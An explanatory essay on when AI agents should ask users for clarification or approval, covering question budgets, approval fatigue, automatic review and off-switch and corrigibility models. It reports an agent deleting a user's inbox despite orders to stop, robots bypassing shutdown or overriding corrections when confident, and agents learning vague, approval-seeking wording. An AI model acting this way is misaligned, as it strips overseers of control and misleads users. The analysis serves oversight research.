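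Other mistakes only waste work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions to build the wrong table for a quarterly report because it assumed calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters.

It takes a person time to read and answer an agent's question, and more time to get back to what they were doing. The agent may also have to wait for the reply. This time adds up when one person runs several agents. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), a growing number of heavy users say that supervising several agents at once leaves them mentally exhausted.

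In the carpet example, a single number *c* stands for all the downsides of asking a question. As calculated earlier, asking is worthwhile when the chance *p* that the user does not mind dirt is between *c*/6 and 1 − *c*/94.

| Cost of a question | Asking pays when *p* is between | Largest risk of unwanted dirt the robot takes without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 and 0.989 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.968 | 3.2% |
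| 5 | 0.833 and 0.947 | 5.3% |

Raising the penalty for a question, *c*, from 1 to 3 mostly affects the lower limit. A robot that is only 40% sure that dirt is fine now takes the detour without asking, which wastes at most six points. The upper limit moves by only 0.02, but not asking is dangerous there because the robot crosses the carpet instead. The risk it accepts is *c*/94, so tripling the penalty triples the risk. Designers who reduce the penalty, for example by making questions easier to read, therefore also make the robot safer.

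### Budgets for questions

The simplest way to limit interruptions is to cap them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such caps with eight language models on four kinds of customer-service and shopping task. Simulated customers revealed their preferences only when asked. The agent had a budget of *N* questions per task, not counting identity checks and confirmations that the company's rules required. Once it had used them, it had to carry on without asking.

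A count shows how often an agent asks but not how well. In the study's example, one agent asks a customer to confirm the only order they have, while another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Each asks once, but only the proposal was worth the interruption. The researchers therefore gave each question an attention cost:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

Here *r* is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable it is, from 0 to 10. A separate language model scores both without seeing the reply. It gives a high *v* only if the conversation does not already contain the answer, the agent cannot look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. The penalty is 1 for a clear, necessary question and 3 for an unreadable, pointless one.

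Two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations, each pair matched for number of questions. When they had a preference, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value of the questions alone predicted their choices almost as well (73.6%). The number of words in the questions predicted them little better than chance (56.7%), so pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do.

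Without a budget, the agents asked 2.84 questions per task on average. Budgets had these effects:

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column better shows how much agents lose when their questions are limited. The figures imply that agents that never asked earned about 35 points out of 100, compared with 49 for agents that could ask freely. An agent limited to one question therefore keeps most of the reward it would earn by asking freely, but loses half of what asking could have added.

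The questions that a three-question budget prevented had added only 1.8 points per unit of the user's attention, about half the usual rate, so a budget is worthwhile only for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention. On research tasks, where the simulated user had between 2 and 20 clues and gave one per question, budgets saved much less attention (15.6%) and were not clearly worthwhile.

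Gentler methods did little to reduce the attention that agents' questions took up. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced it by only 16%. A rule adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method, which compared the expected information gain with a threshold, did not reduce it at all.

The models also differed greatly in how well they asked. On telephone-company tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Under one plausible penalty for taking up the user's attention, the three best askers did best when allowed two or three questions, and the other five when allowed only one. The best askers should be allowed to interrupt more because their questions are more worth answering.

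A flat cap on questions can block one that would have prevented a side effect. The reward in this study may not fall when that happens, because it measures whether the agent completed the task. Designers can reduce this danger by exempting confirmations before harmful or irreversible actions, much as the study exempted confirmations that company rules required.

### When an answer comes too late

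Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly missing information loses its value during a task. In 84 task versions with something left out, they supplied the missing fact after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally needs. The agents could not ask questions, so the results depend on when the information arrived, not on whether an agent noticed it was missing.

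The missing fact was about the goal (what to produce), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context. The table shows the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
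| Tool use, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Programming, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Programming, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Programming, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, facts about the goal were very valuable 10% of the way through but had lost about three-quarters of that value by 30%. Facts about the input helped a little until about halfway. On the programming tasks, every kind of fact in the table helped even at 90%, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Perhaps an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can recover from choosing the wrong tool. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.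 There was too little evidence about context to draw conclusions, and the agents failed too often on the third set of tasks, office work, for timing to matter much.

The researchers explain the decline by how far the agent has committed itself. If *C*(*t*) is the share of its actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing fact, then

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

because the agent cannot take those actions back. A missing goal affects nearly everything the agent does, while missing data affect only the steps that use them. For a side effect, the loss can be sudden. The answer to the carpet question keeps its full value until the robot's wheels touch the carpet, and if the stain is permanent, it is worth nothing afterwards. A robot that needs to ask before an irreversible action should therefore time its question by that action rather than by how much of the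 task it has done.

In 300 further sessions on office tasks, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The two models that asked mostly did so too late for questions about the goal to be useful. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Asking every question at the start doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent often finds the gaps only by exploring, as the tests with missing requirements showed.

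### Several agents, one person

A person who runs several agents may find several questions waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled this situation mathematically. Each agent has a task with one missing fact, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the fact, do other work that doesn't need it, or wait. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is free with probability *a* in each period and, when free, answers one question. If the agent finds the fact first, it withdraws its question.

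Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *ρ* be the probability that the records contain the fact, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *ρα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *ρ* + *ρ*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

The numerator is the chance that the fact is there, *k* searches missed it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that all *k* searches fail, for any reason. With *ρ* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% on the next five.

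The model charges separately for each period of delay, each search, each notification and each answer. Once an agent has no other work and has sent its question, it should keep searching, whenever the manager is busy, as long as

*q*(*k*) × (cost of an answer + *w*/*a*) > cost of a search

where *w* is the cost of one period's delay. A successful search saves the manager's answer and an expected wait of 1/*a* periods. If an answer and a period's delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1 and the manager is free half the time, success saves 3 points. Searching is then worthwhile while *q*(*k*) is above 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures.

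An agent can do better by asking sooner when it has other work to do. With nothing else to do, it would be idle while it waited for an answer, so it may do better to try a promising search first, although a failed search wastes effort and delays the question. If the agent has other work, the search delays that work too, so it may do better to ask at once and work while it waits. In one of the paper's examples, adding a unit of work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases. Letting agents withdraw questions can also raise this chance while lowering the total burden. So an agent that asks less isn't necessarily making better use of people's time.

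Wang, Liu and Wang prove that with several agents, no method of giving each question a priority based on its own task and answering the highest first is always optimal. In their example, the manager is always free, and one search will find a fact if the records contain it.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

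If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 instead of 6.135 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, answering B first is better than answering A first, with an expected total cost of 7.360 instead of 7.650. The order of A and B reverses, although neither task has changed, because B and C will probably both still need answers if the manager answers A first. If the manager answers B first, A will probably find its own fact, which leaves the manager free to answer C. No fixed score for each task can therefore rank A and B correctly in both cases.

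The best plan for a large group takes too long to compute, so the researchers approximate it with problems about one or two tasks. If *V*ᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task *i* when it has a manager to itself, and *V*ᵢⱼ is the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share one, the estimated cost of the whole group is

Σ *V*ᵢ + Σ (*V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ)

with the second sum over all pairs. The part in brackets is what two tasks lose by sharing a person. For example, suppose two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1, can get their facts only from the manager and have no other work. The cheaper task waits an extra 1/*a* periods, so if the manager is free half the time, sharing costs 2. In each period, the policy picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

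Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible, and at worst 1.87%. On average, it reduced cost by 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 31% compared with asking in random order, and 29% compared with searching once and then asking. Its advantage over a policy that ignores the fact that the manager is shared grew from 2.3% with 4 tasks to 12.1% with 48. Much of this advantage came from searching more, because an agent that finds its own answer also frees the manager for the others.

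The researchers also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks under the policy. When searches were expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% over the policy that ignores sharing if the manager was rarely free, but nothing if the manager was always free, because every agent then asked. The size of the saving is uncertain because each setting had only ten groups of tasks, but it was close to what the mathematical model predicted.

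In this model, agents never act on a guess, and every answer is correct, so an agent without an answer is delayed but never does harm. To include side effects, the model would have to let agents guess and penalize wrong guesses. A question that might prevent serious damage could then take priority over an urgent one where a wrong guess would be harmless.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem developers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its programming agent. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

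Stronger evidence comes from a controlled coding study that Anthropic commissioned. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command early on. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

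The wording of prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. It links 80 to users who had let the agent act without approval and 31 to uninformative prompts. A prompt typically shows a command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but permits anything the script contains.

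Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a reviewer's fatigue affects safety. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Dangerous actions can get through because the agent didn't ask about them, or because it asked so often that the reviewer tired and missed them. With *C* = 25 and 125 actions, asking about roughly 64% of them worked best and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the agent asked about everything. The best rate was between 64% and 72% for all three capacities tested. These numbers depend on an assumed fatigue curve and a deliberately difficult set of actions, so they don't show how often a real agent should ask. But if people tire at all like this, asking about everything is not the safest policy.

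In the carpet example, a little carelessness is enough to make asking worse than taking the detour. Suppose that *p* = 0.5, the robot loses 1 point for asking a question, and 5% of the time a tired user says yes without reading it. Half of these careless answers do no harm, because the user doesn't mind dirt. The other half lose 94 points each, which reduces the average value of asking by 0.05 × 0.5 × 94 = 2.35 points, from 6 to 3.65. The robot should therefore take the detour, which is worth 4.

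Fatigue also complicates the guarantees for agents with a mentor, because the proofs assume that the mentor answers the thirty-thousandth question as carefully as the first. The proofs also show that an agent that asks too rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments.

Attackers may exploit tired reviewers too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-sounding summary.

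### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's early 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it 750 times. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes that someone can undo, but it doesn't help if the agent deletes the only copy of a file before anyone can react.

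Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval before acting. In 32% of the cases where people interrupted it, they were correcting it or giving it missing technical information, some of which it could presumably have asked for. These figures don't measure whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

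An agent might be able to ask before every irreversible action without asking often. In the same study, only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent could recognise these actions reliably, it would need to ask about them only once in roughly 125 actions. Claude made these classifications from limited information, so the true share could be different. Many changes that can be undone in principle are also a nuisance to undo.

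### Fewer interruptions, and what they risk

**Batching.** An agent can collect several questions and ask them together. This reduces interruptions and solves the problem of the two rugs, where neither answer was useful without the other. But a question about the goal may lose most of its value if the agent delays asking it, and a long list of questions is harder to answer well.

An agent can instead present its whole plan for approval before it starts. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its permission requests. People evidently do read plans, though attention may not explain the whole difference, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. A plan can still leave out a side effect the agent has not foreseen, and approval at the start does not cover what the agent discovers later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues,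 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end.

An agent that keeps a record of what its user has said can avoid asking twice. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against such a record, which reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% under the same budget. The check removed 20% of the questions with the lowest value scores but only 5% of those with the highest. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

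An agent may fail to ask a question because it mistakes something else for the answer. On shopping tasks, the agents sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for the customer's preferences, so they didn't ask what the customer wanted. Requiring a specific reason for blocking each question mostly fixed this.

Even a real answer may not hold for later requests. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a lasting preference. A robot could wrongly conclude from ten hurried approvals that its owner doesn't mind dirt, and it would then stop asking the question that could reveal the mistake. A refusal can be just as ambiguous, because it may apply to one action or to the whole approach.

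**Standing permissions.** Users can also set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything". A rule that a program enforces is stronger than an instruction to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

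Many people write approval rules that are far too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from a command line had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. 62% of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again".

Yan tested standing rules with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

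| | Approve every action | AI reviewer first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules saw fewer prompts but blocked the least, and they didn't clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them. They individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. It isn't clear why they approved more than the others did. They may have felt protected by their rules. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan added some participants to this one later.

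**Automatic review.** A second AI model can decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code has done this by default on most of its plans since August 2026. A model checks each potentially risky action, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. In the test with the paid testers, this check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in a similar mode of its programming tool were interrupted.

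The check does less well on side effects that agents cause while trying to help. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The check also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so it can't account for preferences that nobody has mentioned.

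Flagging the right actions also doesn't guarantee that people will stop them. In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval every time, and users approved 46% of them.

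## When the answers are wrong or misunderstood

Users who approve nearly half of the actions they never asked for are giving their agent wrong answers. Even an honest person may not know the answer, may misunderstand the question, or may mean something narrower than the agent thinks. Most of the calculations so far assumed instead that one honest answer resolves the agent's uncertainty.

In the carpet example, suppose the robot is 90% sure that dirt is fine, a question costs 1 point, and the answer is right with probability *q*. A robot that asks and obeys then scores, on average,

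0.9 × [10*q* + 4(1 − *q*)] + 0.1 × [4*q* − 90(1 − *q*)] − 1 = 14.8*q* − 6.4

With perfect answers this is 8.4. The detour is worth 4, so the robot should take it without asking if *q* is below about 0.70. If the robot is only 50% sure, its score from asking is 50*q* − 44, which beats the detour only when the user is right more than 96% of the time. A wrong "yes" loses 94 points, compared with 6 for a wrong "no", and only a user who minds dirt can give a wrong "yes".

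Asking again helps if the user's mistake was a slip, but not if the user wrongly believes that the robot's wheels are clean, because they will give the same answer again.

### How answers fail

Sometimes the person doesn't know what the action will do. An owner may let the robot cross the carpet without knowing that the robot has just come in from the garden. Similarly, some of the files described earlier were damaged because the prompts didn't make clear to users what the action would do.

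The person and the agent may also describe the world differently. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that methods for learning from feedback generally assume the agent asks in terms people understand, although its model may not match theirs. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an abstract example in which a person distinguishes a better action from a worse one, while the agent treats them as a single action and always performs the worse one. In the carpet robot's house, the owner might distinguish crossing with clean wheels from crossing with muddy ones, while the robot has only one action, "cross". The robot could then cross with muddy wheels after the owner had approved crossing only with clean ones. Agents can also misunderstand a clear answer, as when the agents doing freelance programming jobs got some requirements wrong even though the client had fully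 explained them.

There is better evidence about careless answers, such as the coding study in which most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Finally, a correct answer can do harm if the agent applies it too widely. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a mandate is more than a preference the agent has inferred. By that standard, a robot should not treat "the owner probably doesn't mind" as permission. Claude Code's automatic check made a similar mistake when it treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one. Preferences can also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions between an assistant and a person whose preference can differ from one round to the next.

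The robot can therefore treat an old permission like any other evidence about a new case. If asking again loses the robot 1 point and gets an honest, correct answer, it should ask unless it is at least 98.9% sure that the old "yes" still applies. The same upper limit applies to a robot that has never asked.

### The off-switch game

Researchers often study these problems as assistance games. A person and an agent share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has to learn it from what the person does and says. An older name for these games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Exact solutions usually take too much computation, but approximate ones can work on a large scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a method that helped players in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

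Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

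Δ = E[*π*(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. A person who never errs allows exactly the actions with a positive value. Δ is then the smaller of two averages, the expected benefit of the action when it is good and the expected harm when it is bad, each weighted by its probability. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

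This is the value of information in another form. If the carpet robot's alternative to crossing is the detour, *U* is 6 when the user doesn't mind dirt and −94 when the user does. Δ is then the smaller of 6*p* and 94(1 − *p*), which is what the carpet question was worth before subtracting the penalty for asking.

Real people make mistakes. The paper models a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

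*π*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

A larger *β* means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

Δ = *σ*² · E[*π′*(*U*)] − |*μ*| · *P*(correction)

Here *π′* is how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The term with *σ*² is the benefit of decisions that depend on how good the action is. The other term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. The table applies the formula to an action that the robot expects to be worth 1 point. With *β* = 1, the person allows an action worth 1 point 73% of the time.

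| Robot's uncertainty (*σ*) | Gain from waiting if the person never errs | Gain from waiting if *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |

As the robot becomes more certain, the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero with a perfect person and becomes a loss with a fallible one. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give its passenger a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the person is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

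The model probably underestimates how often tired users make mistakes, because it doesn't account for people who approve without reading. With *β* = 1, the person would allow an action worth −5 points less than 1% of the time, but most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less able to propose anything worth approving, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

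The result also depends on the game having only one round. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds with one action worth −1 and another worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person orders it to switch off. But the robot could still find the good action in the 99 remaining rounds, so it stays on. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", solves this problem, because an order to switch off then means that none of the robot's actions is worth taking. Freedman and Gleave also warn that people find long plans harder to judge than single actions. If a person mistakenly approves a plan and the robot trusts that approval, the robot learns a false preference and may act on it later.

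### Should a robot obey?

A robot that infers what people want will sometimes disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

They prove that if the robot's model is right, the best robot of this kind does better on average than the obedient one, unless the person always gives the best possible order, in which case it also obeys and the two do equally well. After enough orders, it can recognise a mistaken order because it doesn't fit the others. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn. Plaut and colleagues allow for a mentor who makes mistakes, but prove only that the agent does nearly as well as that mentor.

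An incomplete model can turn this advantage into harm. Suppose a robot can take three routes, lasting 10, 12 and 15 minutes, and its owner orders it to take the 12-minute route because only that one avoids the rug. If the robot's model of preferences includes only travel time, it can't explain the order, because someone in a hurry would choose 10 minutes and someone who wanted a delay would choose 15. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and drives over the rug.

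In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from acting independently. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also favour a robot that acts on whichever preferences make the orders so far most likely, without any prior opinion about them. Such a robot follows the first order it receives if any preferences in its model could make that order the best, and it behaves the same even if it misjudges how often the person errs.

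The robot can use this to test its model. It obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order. If the answer is often no, its model probably lacks a feature, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when the model was complete.

Carey shows that the check can miss a mismatch between the owner's and the robot's descriptions. If the owner always orders the robot to cross with clean wheels, and the robot's only category is "cross", it predicts every order correctly. It therefore passes the check, but then crosses with mud on its wheels.

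### Confident and wrong

An agent that treats answers as evidence can ignore them if it is confident enough. Suppose the carpet robot is 99.9% sure that dirt is fine and believes that users answer correctly 90% of the time. After one "no", it is still 99.1% sure, so it treats the answer as a mistake and crosses. A second "no" brings its estimate below 94%, the point at which the detour becomes better. If it had started at 100%, no number of refusals would have lowered its estimate.

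Carey's main example shows how an ordinary programming error can cause this. A risky action is worth 2 points or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The person can tell the robot to shut down, but the faulty robot expects at least 2 points from the risky action whatever the person wants, so it takes that action despite the order. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the robot can earn in all the other cases together.

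If the designers instead hard-wire the robot to shut down on command, the person can earn 0.9 points on average by ordering the safe action and stopping any robot that disobeys. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can find a way to. Carey would like a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a broader objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it is unsure has less reason to defer as it learns, and none once it has learned all it can, even if its starting assumptions have led it to the wrong conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is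 unsure only what that colour is, so it might well ask people about the colour but would never ask whether they want paperclips.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent whose assumptions include the truth, and which learns correctly, will know what people want by the time it stops deferring. This is a fair reply, but someone still has to write those assumptions, and nobody knows how to do that for everything people care about. The formal results also depend on demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person observes.

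Another reply is that agents should read more into what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants shape A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is just building, without trying to tell it anything, reasons that this move was certain under A and had a 50% chance under B. If its earlier probability for A was *b*, the new one is

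2*b* / (1 + *b*)

This exceeds one half only if *b* was above one third. So a robot that was more than two-thirds sure of B will build B whatever the person does.

In their solution, the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to send a message. Someone who wanted B could have put a block on top, which would have pointed clearly to B, so a block at the side must mean A. In the ideal case, the robot becomes certain of A after one move, however unlikely it had seemed. The proof covers games in which each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't make the person worse off. It also requires that the robot initially gave the true goal some probability, so the solution wouldn't help the robot that started at 100%.

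A designer can also require deference directly, instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate scores for five things, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible changes, and doing the task. The weights differ so much that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. In the one-step version, the agent always waits for the person's decision, however often that person errs and whatever either of them knows.

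This stops agents from ignoring correct answers, but the answers can still be wrong. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and producing good results are logically independent, and that the expected benefit to people depends on a vigilant overseer. An obedient carpet robot whose user is right 60% of the time scores 2.48, less than it would score by taking the detour. An agent that waits before every action asks as often as possible, which makes careless answers more likely.

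### When the agent knows things the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the agent knows whether its code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

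| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks "may I run the code?", the person has to answer without knowing whether the code is old or new. The person's best policy is then to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the pair now gets the 3 points for running old code on version 1.0, which the person would have blocked. So even when the person reasons perfectly and both want the same thing, the agent can do better by not always asking.

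But the agent's question left out a fact the person needed. If the agent could add "this is the new type", the person could make the right choice every time, and the pair would earn 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers to the person.

Letting the person see more, or letting the agent send a few more messages, can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent's best policy is always to ask when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the best average score rises from 1 to 1.33, but the agent asks about only one of its two types of code. These changes raise the score, so they are bad only if the score leaves out something people care about, which Garber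 and colleagues warn will often be the case. They also assume one round, no penalty for asking and a person who reasons well, and they leave open how common such cases are in practice.

### Questions that steer the answer

The carpet robot could ask "May I take the quick way?" or "May I leave mud on the carpet?" Suppose that users who don't mind dirt say yes to both. Users who do mind say yes to the vague question 30% of the time, because they don't think of the mud, and to the clear one 2% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the robot is 80% sure that dirt is fine and a question costs 1 point, the results are:

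| Question | Chance of a "yes" | Average score if the robot obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 86% | 2.16 |
| Clear | 80.4% | 7.42 |

The clear question is much better for the user, but a robot trained to get approval would learn to ask the vague one. It could learn this without intending to mislead anyone, because training would favour the wording that got more approvals. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related risk for agents that learn their values from what they observe. Such an agent chooses the values it will end up with when it chooses what to observe. For example, an agent that would rather be allowed to cross carpets has a reason to ask the question most likely to teach it that carpets don't matter.

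Even an agent with the same goals as the person may have a reason to withhold information. Garber and colleagues consider a person who doesn't realise that being asked a question is a clue about the agent's information. Giving this person more information can lead to worse decisions.

One remedy is to reward the agent for results the person wanted instead of for approval. In an assistance game, a "yes" matters only as evidence. After a "yes" to the vague question, a robot that knew how wording affects people would be only 93% sure that dirt is fine, which is not enough to cross. After a "yes" to the clear question, it would be 99.5% sure, so it would prefer to ask the clear question. But the robot needs a good estimate of how people respond to each wording, and one that took every "yes" at face value would gain nothing from asking clearly.

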